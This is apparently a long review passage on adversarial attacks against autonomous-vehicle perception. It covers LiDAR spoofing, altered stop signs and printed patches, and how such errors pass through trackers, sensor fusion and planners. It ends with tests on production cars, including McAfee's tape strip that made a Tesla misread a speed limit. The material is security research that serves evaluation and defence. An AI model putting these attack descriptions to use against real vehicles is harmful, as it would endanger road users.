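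Some researchers test against a fully informed attacker even though they accept that one is unlikely. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) call white-box access to network intrusion detectors highly unrealistic. They still gave their attacker full knowledge when they tested about 2,200 configurations, so that the results would also cover weaker attackers.

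The easiest method may also change. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the models themselves will eventually take the least effort. Evaluators who choose a threat model by comparing effort will need to repeat the comparison as vehicles and their defences change.

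## The case for judging attacks by what the whole machine does

A third group of researchers judges an attack by the machine's physical behaviour, because fooling a detector achieves nothing if the car drives on as before. Their view is compatible with both attackers described so far, the fully informed one and the one who picks the easiest method. They object only to ending the test at the detector's output.

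In a modular car, an error has to get through several stages before it causes harm, so its chance of causing harm is the product of its chances of getting through each one. Suppose stickers mislead the detector 90% of the time, 20% of those errors survive comparison with the other sensors, and 50% of the remaining errors alter the planned path. The attack then changes the car's driving 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5). Halving any one of these figures halves the result, so engineers can make the car safer by improving the sensor comparison or the planner as well as the detector.

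### From attack to error to impact

Zhang and colleagues give the fullest account of these stages in their review of 121 papers from 2015 to 2025. They drew a graph for each attack. Attack nodes represent physical interference, such as a patch or a laser; error nodes represent errors inside the system, such as reporting a car where there is none; and impact nodes represent physical results, such as hard braking or a collision. Arrows connect the nodes, and each arrow has a condition that must hold before the error can pass along it. An arrow can start from several nodes at once, for example when an object disappears only if the camera and the LiDAR both miss it.

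Most of the conditions concern four properties of the error.

| Property | What it describes | Least favourable to the attacker | Most favourable to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker's control over the error | The error is uncontrolled | The attacker can reliably produce a chosen error |
| Continuity | How steadily the error lasts | It affects a single frame | It appears in every frame |
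| Intensity | The size of the error | It looks like an ordinary fault | It is much larger than ordinary faults |
| Distance | How near the vehicle the error appears | It is too far away to affect the vehicle directly | It is close enough to need an immediate response |

An error normally keeps its ratings as it moves between modules, but some modules change them. Written rules keep the graphs consistent. For example, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can't score above medium for continuity. Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their disagreements.

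The ratings are not probabilities, so a graph can show what an attack needs but not how often it would work. Fifteen specialists each checked the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% called it correct or largely correct on each of six aspects, but only 53% approved of how it represented uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to realistic experiments, not a replacement.

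### A false car ahead

In one example, an attacker uses laser pulses to add false points to a LiDAR reading, so that a car brakes for a vehicle that doesn't exist. The error can reach the brakes by two routes.

On the direct route, the detector reports a car immediately ahead and the planner brakes. This requires the detector to classify the false points as a vehicle, the LiDAR data to outweigh the camera data, and the false car to appear close enough to need an immediate response. Zhang and colleagues consider closeness the main obstacle. A real car a few metres away returns a dense set of points, and imitating one within 5 metres is still difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

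The other route starts with a false car at medium distance. The tracker links its successive positions into a moving object, the prediction module extends that movement into the real car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. The attacker does not have to imitate a nearby car, but the false car must move and persist over many frames. Zhang and colleagues judge this route more feasible with existing lasers, based on published results for the separate steps rather than a test of the complete route.

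Sensor fusion can stop the error on either route, because the camera records an empty road. Whether it does depends on how the system resolves the disagreement between the sensors. If the system accepts a car only when both sensors report one, an attack on the LiDAR alone can't create a false car, but an attack on either sensor can hide a real one. If it accepts a report from either sensor, hiding a car becomes harder, but faking one becomes easier. Real fusion software weighs the evidence in more complex ways, but its designers still have to balance these two risks.

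An attack that fools the detector must also get past the tracker. In their 2023 simulations of altered stop signs, Wang and colleagues set the tracker for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, to start following an object after four consecutive detections and drop it after six consecutive misses. If an attack makes a false car appear in 70% of frames, independently each time, the chance that it appears in four particular frames in a row is 24% (0.7⁴). If an attack hides a real car at the same rate, the chance of six misses in a row is 12% (0.7⁶). Another tracker they used drops an object only after 40 consecutive misses, and the chance of that is below one in a million. The true chances are higher because an attacker gets many such runs of frames on one approach and neighbouring frames are similar. Even so, a modest change to the tracker can matter more than a large change in the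 detector's accuracy.

### How later modules enlarge errors

Tracking and prediction can also help an attack. A tracker fills the gaps between intermittent detections, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as able to raise an error's continuity from medium to high. A false car that flickers in the detector's output can reach the planner as a steady object.

Prediction can turn a small error in position into a large one. Suppose interference makes a neighbouring car seem to move 0.3 metres sideways in half a second. The tracker calculates a sideways speed of 0.6 metres per second. If the prediction module projects that speed forward for three seconds, it adds another 1.8 metres. The predicted position is then off by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane, and the planner may brake for a car that isn't moving sideways.

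Errors in the car's estimate of its own position spread in a similar way. The car uses this estimate to place other road users on its map, so a localisation error can affect detection, prediction and planning at once.

Even with these effects, an attack still needs a precise and lasting error. Zhang, who had worked on an earlier attack on prediction, found that sustaining the error over six frames was much harder than producing it in one. Production-style software also discards many of the errors that such attacks rely on. Apollo smooths the paths of tracked objects before it predicts their movement, and may make no prediction for an object moving too slowly. It uses the neural predictor that researchers have attacked, but only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Otherwise, it bases its predictions largely on the lane layout.

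One published attack uses small errors in the detected position of a parked car to produce a large predicted movement. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would not predict a stationary car's movement at all, though they infer this from its design and did not repeat the attack on it. Their inference is still a good reason to doubt results from a few AI models that researchers have connected themselves, since such a pipeline may lack the simple checks of a full driving system.

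### What most attack papers leave untested

Zhang and colleagues catalogued 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion. For most of the 59, nobody knows whether the error would persist after fusion. Fusion does not always prevent it, since one published attack altered only the LiDAR data but still determined the combined result.

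Tests of ordinary faults, which were not designed to defeat sensor fusion, suggest that its protection against attacks will vary a great deal. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) simulated camera and LiDAR faults in Apollo, which combines the two sensors. The fusion handled two camera faults badly: overexposed images led to an average of 28 safety violations, and light scattering inside the camera led to an average of 33. It handled changes in lens brightness almost completely, with an average of only 0.5 violations.

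Zhang and colleagues identify other obstacles that component tests tend to hide. Weather, lighting and limited knowledge of the target all make attacks less precise. One attack uses the victim's LiDAR data, which an outsider is unlikely to have, to calculate false satellite-positioning signals. Lasers and other light sources aimed at cameras work less well on nearby objects, which fill more of the image, show more detail and are the most likely to make a car brake or swerve.

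Failing to detect an obstacle directly ahead can lead straight to a collision, but a misread sign, a delayed detection or a wrong prediction causes harm only with certain road layouts and traffic. An evaluator who reports a success rate for attacks that cause these situational errors should also report how often the necessary situation occurs, or how easily an attacker could arrange it.

### Altered signs and clothing in a full driving system

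The altered stop signs in Wang and colleagues' first tests never made the simulated car run a stop sign, because they were too weak at the distances where the car had to brake. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector, YOLO v3, detected an altered sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker retained it, much as production cars keep signs in memory.

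However, the finding of no violations depended on the rest of the system. Wang and colleagues tested one of the original attacks at 35 miles per hour with different tracker settings and braking strengths. With Apollo's tracker settings, the car ran the stop sign in 20% of runs when it braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, and in none when it braked at 6. With the settings from Autoware, another open-source driving system, it ran the sign in 50% of runs with the weaker braking and in none with the stronger. Stronger braking let the car wait until it was closer to the sign, where the detector worked better. When the researchers redesigned the attack around the car's braking behaviour, it succeeded in at least 90% of runs under all four combinations.

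Attacks designed against a detector alone can sometimes defeat the whole system. An older attack, which uses a patterned T-shirt to hide the wearer from pedestrian detectors, caused crashes in simulation without any redesign. The car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs across three detectors and three speeds. Against YOLO v2, the oldest detector, the pattern hid the wearer in at least 86% of frames at every distance beyond 15 metres, when the car still had room to brake. The simulations used detection errors modelled digitally from real footage, so the result is stronger evidence about what happens when a detector misses a pedestrian than about how well a printed shirt works on the street.

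### Attacks known to reach the vehicle's behaviour

For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for attacks that affected the vehicle's behaviour. Of the 9,748 papers they found, published up to January 2024, they kept the 21 that tested an attack on a learned model running as part of an autonomous system and reported a failure of the whole system. Eighteen concerned cars and three concerned drones. Most tests took place in simulators.

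The 21 papers show that errors can spread through the system and cause a crash, a sudden stop or a lane departure. They can't show how often this happens, because the selection excluded papers that reported no system-level failure. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also found little research into why some errors stop before they affect the vehicle, although such research would help engineers decide which safeguards to strengthen.

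The attacks split fairly evenly between fusion systems, which combine several kinds of sensor, and systems that use only one kind. This differs from the four in 59 that Zhang and colleagues counted, but the taxonomy includes only papers with a full system and a successful attack. In one of these papers, researchers 3D-printed a traffic cone that both the camera and the LiDAR missed, and the simulated car drove into it. Nearly every attack on a fusion system required full knowledge of the model.

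Most of the attackers in the 21 papers knew the model completely and had no inside knowledge of the rest of the vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should not rely on keeping the system's design secret. That is sensible advice, but Wang and colleagues' redesigned attack shows that some knowledge of the vehicle can turn a failed attack into a successful one. An evaluation should therefore state separately what the attacker knows about the model and about the system around it.

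### Newer closed-loop results

Closed-loop tests often give lower attack success rates than tests on recorded data, because the car can brake or steer away. *KG-ASG* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic situations for testing planners, gives this as a reason not to compare the two rates directly.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The attacker could not examine or query either program and interfered only with the camera images. The programs' other sensors worked normally. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for each collision with another vehicle.

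Transfuser scored 100 without interference and 0.13 when every image was blurred. Blurring one image in eleven, about twice a second, reduced its score to 36, which corresponds to a complete route with two vehicle collisions. Interfuser, which has an additional safety controller, scored 74 without interference, 1.5 with constant blur and 70 with one image in eleven blurred. But the controller also caused unnecessary stops, which kept Interfuser from finishing the route in time even without an attack.

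The same study tested simulated electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the image. Strong interference had erratic effects: Transfuser scored 0.26 when it appeared in every frame, 100 when it appeared in every fourth frame, and 21.6 when it appeared in every eleventh. When Transfuser scored 0.26, it covered only about three metres of the 1,130-metre route and committed no recorded violation, so the low score reflects a car that got stuck rather than one that crashed into traffic.

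The effect of the interference looks far more regular in a component test. Liao, Yan and colleagues developed the simulation method that Sahu and colleagues used. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025), they applied it to 10,000 traffic images and measured how well three models found road users and other objects. In clear weather, the accuracy score of one model, YOLOP, fell from 0.755 to 0.648 under mild interference, 0.438 under moderate and 0.255 under severe. The other two models' scores fell in much the same way.

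Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect on driving depends on whether the strips cover something important at a critical moment. Chance probably also plays a large part, because they used a single route and one extra collision removes 40% of the score. Their results are good evidence that camera interference can cause serious driving errors even when other sensors work, but they are too irregular to rank attacks by severity. Ranking them would take many repeated drives on different routes.

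Attackers can also corrupt the data that vehicles send to one another. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested this in CARLA. The attack made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked a lane appear to be outside it. The approaching car braked late in four of ten cases. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and in the worst case the car was still moving at 22 kilometres per hour with 0.1 seconds left. The researchers' own defence detected the false data in all 22 runs across this scenario and a second one, whether or not the attack succeeded. Unlike an attack with a printed patch, this one requires a way to send false data to other vehicles.

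Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, examined what happens after a patch has worked. They studied OpenPilot, which steers and controls the speed of ordinary cars while a person supervises. They changed the model's output by amounts that earlier studies had reported, rather than printing patches, and simulated 100 seconds of driving. This method isolates the value of each safeguard, but it can't show how often a patch would succeed.

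Emergency braking worked much better with its own sensor than with the corrupted distance estimate used by the rest of the software. Steering errors were harder to correct than errors in following distance, although very alert drivers prevented more of the resulting accidents. The standard simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react, during which a car at 50 miles per hour travels about 56 metres. Chen and colleagues also found that safeguards could conflict. A threat model that lists only "emergency braking" or "a human driver" as a defence therefore omits details that can decide the outcome.

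### Results for one system and version

The main objection to whole-system testing is that its results apply only to the system and software version tested. The same detector may run in many vehicles with different trackers, sensors and brakes, and a manufacturer may update any of these parts soon after the test. A weakness in the detector, by contrast, may affect every product that uses it.

According to Chen and colleagues, OpenPilot supports more than 300 car models. Some cars have a separate sensor for emergency braking, others use the same data as the driver-assistance software, and some turn emergency braking off while that software is running. A patch that misleads OpenPilot's model could therefore have different consequences in different cars. The rest of the system also affected Wang and colleagues' stop-sign results, where changing the tracker and the braking strength moved the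 violation rate from zero to 50%.

Component results don't always carry over either. Wang and colleagues obtained images of altered stop signs from the researchers who had designed them to defeat Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The success rate in the new tests was only 5.2%, which Wang and colleagues think may be because their copy of the detector was trained differently. Two products can contain a component with the same name and still respond differently to the same attack.

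The objection is a strong argument for keeping component tests, but not for using them alone. Component tests can reveal a shared weakness early and with little effort, and whole-system tests can then establish which vehicles it endangers. Recording what stopped an attack, as well as whether the vehicle failed, also helps. If a car stopped at an altered sign because its tracker had kept the sign in memory, its engineers know to repeat the test after changing the tracker, but they may not need to repeat it after changing the entertainment system.

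Automation can make repeated testing cheaper. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that connects simulated driving to vehicle hardware and real vehicles, and includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. Most closed-loop evidence still comes from simulators, though researchers have tested a laser attack on a real vehicle under software control. Until such tests are routine, if a system passes only because a tracker or second sensor compensates for a weak detector, the result should apply only to versions that still include that component, and engineers should treat the detector's weakness as unrepaired.

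## How printed patches fare outside the computer

Several of the whole-system tests described above simulate detection errors that researchers had measured elsewhere. How often a printed pattern causes such errors depends on how it is printed and the conditions under which the camera captures it. From 2016 to 2018, researchers argued about how often this happens, partly because they were testing different kinds of model at different distances.

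### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

Early work on adversarial examples assumed that an attacker could feed an image file directly into a model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and passed the cropped pictures to a classifier, a model that gives one label to a whole image.

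Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed adversarial images that had fooled a classifier, then counted how many it now labelled correctly. When a simple one-step method changed each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, 12.5% of the images no longer fooled the classifier. With a limit of 2, 61% no longer did. A more refined method fooled the classifier most often on the computer, but 72% to 90% of its images failed after printing. Among images that had fooled the classifier with high confidence, 88% to 93% failed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the refined method relies on subtle combinations of pixel values that printing and photography destroy.

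The test conditions were easy, with ordinary indoor light and the phone facing the page. Even so, the classifier recognised only about 80% of the unaltered photographs after printing. It recognised 36% of those with the strongest one-step changes, so the attack accounts for about 43 of the 64 percentage points of error.

A later repeat, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), had a different result. Printing destroyed changes that had been computed without allowing for it, and the classifier labelled those images correctly. Changes that did allow for printing often reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero on the printed images, but worked poorly on the digital files before printing. An attack's physical success rate can therefore be higher than its digital one.

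In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that most attacks on a moving car would fail because the car would misread an altered sign only from a small range of distances. They printed stop signs on A4 paper and ran the detector YOLO on photographs of them. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and between 29% and 57% of the altered ones, depending on the attack method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and between 27% and 33% of the altered ones.

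The result at 1.5 metres is weaker than it looks because YOLO already missed most ordinary signs at that distance, leaving little room for an attack to make a difference. The same experiment also tested coarser patterns computed against a classifier, and one of them worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found 7% of the signs with that pattern, compared with 30% of the ordinary ones. The comparison used only 30 signs, but it suggests that distance doesn't always weaken an attack.

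In the same month, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reported much greater success with black and white stickers on a real stop sign. One classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photographs, taken from different distances and angles. Some margins were narrow, such as 39% confidence for the speed limit and 30% for the stop sign in one photograph. In video from a moving car, the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The researchers had cropped every image to the sign by hand.

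*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues thought cropping explained the earlier result. A close crop resized to a standard format removes much of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector has to find the sign itself and places its box imprecisely, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage shifted and rescaled.

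But Eykholt and colleagues had designed their stickers to fool classifiers, so this experiment tested only whether the stickers transferred to another kind of model, and couldn't show how a pattern designed against a detector would perform. Lu and colleagues accepted that detectors might be vulnerable, and said only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled one. When Eykholt and colleagues later replaced careful cropping with random crops, the stickers produced the intended wrong label less often, in 70% of images for one classifier and 60% for another. The classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the images, respectively.

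By December 2017 Lu's own group had made patterns that fooled both detectors, including on physical signs, though *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported that this required large changes. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then attacked YOLO v2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). This detector proposes five boxes in each of 361 grid cells, so hiding a sign means keeping its score below the cut-off in all 1,805 boxes.

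The researchers tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of stickers that covered part of it. Indoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in about 85% of frames with either one. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to design the patterns, missed the sign with the poster in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors. With the stickers, it missed the sign in 58.9% of frames indoors and 18.9% outdoors.

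These figures contradict the claim that no physical pattern could fool a detector, but they don't measure the patterns' effect precisely. Eykholt and colleagues counted every frame without a detected sign, including those in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign. YOLO v2 kept a box at 10% confidence, while Faster R-CNN's default cut-off was 80%, so a weakened detection was more likely to count as a miss with Faster R-CNN. Each figure also comes from only 209 to 249 frames, a few seconds of video.

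The set-ups differed in almost every respect:

| Test | Model | Distance and angle | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | Classifier | Printed page, seen almost straight on | Still |
| Lu and colleagues, July 2017 | Detector | A4 prints at 0.5 and 1.5 metres | Still |
| Eykholt and colleagues, July 2017 | Classifiers, with signs cropped by hand | 1.5 to 12 metres and up to 60 degrees; also a straight approach from about 75 metres | Still, then on a car at up to 20 mph |
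| Lu and colleagues, October 2017 | Two detectors | The images and videos from the July sticker tests | Still and moving |
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | Two detectors | From about 9 metres until the sign left the picture | Moving towards the sign |

### Losses between the file and the camera

Printed patches lose some of their effectiveness because printers can produce only a limited range of colours and don't reproduce even those exactly. The rest of the loss depends on how the camera sees the sign.

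Cameras capture less fine detail from farther away. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide spans about 125 pixels at 10 metres and 31 at 40 metres. A detail 2 centimetres across shrinks from about three pixels to less than one, too small for the camera to record properly. Viewing the sign from the side has a similar effect, since it appears only half as wide at 60 degrees from head-on. Eykholt and colleagues found that in poor light, at long range or at sharp angles, only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering remained clear, and the attack failed.

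The first patterns also stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image, possibly because a detector uses the sign's surroundings as well. The stickers did especially badly once part of the sign had left the picture, but the poster, which covered the whole sign, still worked.

Lighting changes a patch's brightness and contrast. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, represent this with a simple equation, in which a printed colour P appears to the camera as

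αP + β,

where α adjusts contrast and β adjusts brightness. If α is 0.5, the difference between the patch's lightest and darkest areas halves. Leaving this step out of their simulation raised attack success by 23 percentage points against one detector and 14 against another. It had a larger effect than the correction for viewing angle.

Kurakin and colleagues had found almost the opposite in digital tests. Changes in brightness and contrast stopped fewer than 5% of the adversarial images made by two methods from working, and fewer than 20% of those made by a third. Blur, noise and image compression stopped up to 80% or 90% of the more delicate images. The two findings are compatible because Kurakin and colleagues brightened or darkened a whole picture that already contained the alteration, whereas Hingun and colleagues matched a patch to the light on a particular sign. Without that step,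 the patch could look far brighter than anything around it.

To allow for these losses, designers choose a pattern that works well on average across many distances, angles and lighting conditions, rather than the one that works best on a single image. A pattern that works well on average can still fail completely in some conditions.

Patterns that survive printing tend to be easier to see, since a camera has to be able to record them. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with altered stop signs. The changes were obvious, but people were still expected to recognise a stop sign.

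### The same patches on simple and realistic signs

Printing and filming thousands of signs is expensive, so most physical tests are small and hard to compare. Hingun and colleagues built REAP to get closer to street conditions on a large scale. It contains 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs, and its software fits a digital patch to each sign's angle and lighting. For comparison, they also ran a simpler test like those common in earlier work, placing one artificial image of each sign type on various backgrounds.

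The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and used one patch for each type of sign. An attack succeeded if the detector had found the original sign but missed or mislabelled the patched one. In the table, "small" means one patch 10 inches square, and "large" means two patches, each 10 by 20 inches. The last column shows results for detectors that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images.

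| Detector | Patch | Success on simple signs | Success on realistic signs | Realistic signs, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Small | 73.1% | 39.2% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF | Small | 88.6% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
| DINO | Small | 56.9% | 28.0% | 0.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | Large | 99.6% | 82.0% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF | Large | 100% | 86.1% | 64.3% |
| DINO | Large | 96.4% | 83.5% | 4.3% |

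The small patch appeared roughly twice as successful in the simple test as in the other. The most vulnerable types of sign also often differed between the two tests, so an evaluator can't correct a digital result by subtracting a standard amount.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than people had believed. That is fair for the small patch, but the large ones still succeeded on more than 80% of signs when the detector had no defence. The threat therefore depends heavily on how much of the sign the patch covers. On a stop sign 36 inches wide, the small patch would cover about 9% of the surface and the large pair about 37%.

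After adversarial training, the DINO detector missed fewer signs with a small patch (1.1%) than without one (6.1%). Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the patches seen in training. Attacks tailored to each sign did somewhat better, but still succeeded against this detector less than 3% of the time. The researchers found the result surprising and called for further work before anyone relied on it.

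REAP is a digital benchmark. To check its realism, the researchers photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, and compared the position and colours of the real patch with those of the simulated one. The comparison is good evidence that the simulated images look right, but weaker evidence that a detector would respond to them as it does to real prints. REAP also uses single photographs, so it can't test whether a patch keeps working while a car approaches.

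In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) computed patches to hide aircraft from detectors that view them from above. The patches reduced detection accuracy by up to 87.86% in digital tests. The physical experiments used scaled-down scenes, so they showed that the patches can still work once printed but did not test them at flying height.

### Recent tests with prints and ink

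*The Outline of Deception* reports a 2025 test in which researchers placed patterns around the edges of traffic signs, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, at angles of up to 15 degrees. The patterns fooled the classifier they were designed for in 78.3% of cases, and three other classifiers in 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7%. All four had correctly recognised prints without the patterns, so the errors came from the patterns.

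If every printed pattern had worked digitally, printing lowered the success rate against the first classifier by about 22 percentage points. Comparison with the highest digital success rate, 84.1%, gives a loss of only about six points. This probably understates the effect, because the digital rate covers the whole test set, while the researchers printed patterns they had selected for strong digital results. Changing the classifier lowered the printed patterns' success rate even more, by another 27 to 35 points.

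The distances were also short. A sign as wide as an A4 page, seen from 1.5 metres, looks as large as a 60-centimetre road sign a little over 4 metres away. Even within this range, the attack succeeded less often as distance increased. Like the sticker experiments of 2017, *The Outline of Deception* tested only a classifier on cropped signs, and it leaves tests on detectors to future work.

Some physical attacks have much higher reported success rates. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a patch made of fluorescent ink, which is nearly invisible until an ultraviolet lamp shines on it. At 200 lux, about as bright as a modestly lit room, the detector YOLOv3 reported a false sign in 98.31% of video frames. At 3,000 lux, the brightest condition tested, the rate was still 89.6%.

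Hiding a real sign was much harder in bright light. Success against YOLOv3 fell from 91.6% at 200 lux to 31.5% at 3,000 lux, and against Faster R-CNN from 87.8% to 25.9%. Even the brightest test was much dimmer than full daylight, which usually exceeds 10,000 lux. The false-sign attack became less successful with speed, working in 98% of frames from a stationary car and 83% at 15 kilometres per hour, which is much slower than normal traffic.

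In these experiments, a Tesla's dashcam only recorded the videos, and research models on a separate computer analysed them. The 98.31% figure therefore doesn't measure Tesla's own sign recognition, and tests on production cars have given quite different results. The figure is good evidence that this attack can create false signs at night on a closed road, but it shouldn't serve as a general success rate for patches.

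### What a decisive test would measure

In 2017 Lu and colleagues thought adversarial examples had a good chance of becoming "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make them work under most viewing conditions. Printed patterns have since fooled research detectors outdoors and from a moving camera, which rules out the strongest version of this view. But none of these experiments shows that one pattern works under most conditions a car encounters, particularly on a detector the pattern's designer has never examined. The closest result is the 18.9% for stickers on Faster R-CNN outdoors, which comes from one short recording and an old model.

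A better test would try the same patches on stored images, then in realistic simulation, and then as full-size prints on real signs. It would use current detectors, including some that were not used to design the patches. The camera should approach at normal traffic speeds, by day and by night, and researchers should report the results separately for each distance. They could then trace any drop in success to printing, lighting, movement or the change of model.

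The test would also need an untouched sign, to measure how often the detector fails anyway, and a sign with an ordinary sticker the same size as the patch, to measure how much of the effect comes from covering part of the sign.

Since a hiding attack has to last for a whole approach, researchers should count approaches as well as frames. That requires many more recordings than most studies have made. If a patch is tested on 20 independent approaches and never hides the sign for a whole approach, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 approaches without a success.

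## Altered traffic signs tested on production cars

The printed-pattern experiments described so far used research models, which anyone can download, inspect and retrain. Outsiders don't know the model, training data or surrounding software of the sign reader in a production car, and they usually see only its final output, a small picture of a sign on the dashboard. An attacker without inside knowledge therefore has to develop the pattern on a substitute model and rely on it also fooling the car's model.

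Researchers disagree about how often altered traffic signs work as an attack, partly because tests on real cars have produced success rates from under 7% to 97%. Much of this range comes from differences in the cars tested, the attacker's goal and the definition of success.

### Tests on a few cars, 2019 to 2022

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive security unit of Harman, an electronics company, reported the first successful physical attack they knew of on a commercial sign reader. They tested whether altered speed-limit signs could fool a car whose sign-recognition model they couldn't examine. They expected fewer than 5% of their designs to transfer to the car, so they screened about 1,500 candidates in the laboratory and printed only a small selection of the most promising.

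The car drove several laps of a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour while the researchers recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal network. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the sign reader, and those signs had the same effect on almost every lap. Because the signs had been screened, 40% is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary altered sign would transfer. But the test shows that someone who can try many designs may find some that work reliably on a closed system.

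The figure also depends on how the researchers scored the car's reactions. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the car read the sign as the number they intended or stopped recognising signs for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car read the sign correctly or ignored it, since ignoring an altered sign is a reasonable response. In a test of a hiding attack, an ignored sign would count as a success.

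In 2020 the security company McAfee described tests on two 2016 Teslas with an older camera system from Mobileye, a large supplier. Stickers designed using a research classifier made the cars read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers removed stickers one at a time and found that a single small strip of tape was enough. When the driver engaged cruise control in a particular way, one car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked before it reached that speed.

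McAfee's test is one of the few in which an altered sign changed how a production car drove. It also supports the critics of computed attacks, because the last alteration, a strip of tape, was very crude. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera did not appear to make the same mistake, though McAfee had tested it very little. Mobileye and Tesla had no plans at the time to fix the older system, so the result still applied to cars already on the road.

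*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) reported success with both hiding and misreading attacks on a brand-new car of an unnamed make. The car could read only speed-limit signs, and it displayed each limit after passing the sign. It showed the correct limit for an ordinary 40 sign but not for either altered version. The evidence is photographs of the car's screen, with no count of runs, so it shows that the attacks could work on this car but not how reliably.

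The same study tested its patterns on four research detectors that had not been used to design them, and the hiding attack succeeded in 71% to 98% of frames. But the researchers had trained all four on the same traffic-sign photographs, so the detectors may share weaknesses. A carmaker's model has probably been trained on different images from different cameras, so high transfer between research models is weak evidence that an attack would transfer to a car.

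### Thirty combinations on four cars

A test on one car can't show whether other cars share its weakness. In their 2024 study of commercial systems, Wang and colleagues tried the same attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They rebuilt three published hiding attacks, including the one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, and prepared each on two substitute models, which gave six altered versions of any sign. They tested 30 combinations of these versions and the cars' sign-reading functions, such as recognising stop signs, three times each.

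Two combinations succeeded in all three runs. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, which the study calls C2. The other 28 combinations failed every time, including all that used the attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers counted successes. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, scored individual video frames on research models. On a production car, an attack can fail for the whole run if the camera recognises the sign in a single frame.

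An average over attacks also understates what a persistent attacker could achieve, because such an attacker would try several versions and keep one that worked. The 30 combinations cover five functions, each tested against six versions. Only one function, C2's stop-sign reader, was vulnerable, and only to two of the six versions. A manufacturer that tested just one or two published attacks on it could easily have concluded that it was safe.

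A combination that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. But because all 84 runs failed, it is very unlikely that many of the 28 combinations had a moderate chance of working under these conditions.

Wang and colleagues drove only at 5 miles per hour, on sunny afternoons, on the roof of a car park. The low speed could have made hiding a sign either harder or easier. A car at 5 miles per hour takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, compared with about 2 seconds at 35 miles per hour, which gives it roughly seven times as many chances to recognise the sign. But slow driving in good light also gives the camera sharp images, which help preserve the detail that printed patterns rely on. The tests don't show whether the attacks would do better or worse in normal traffic, in rain or at night.

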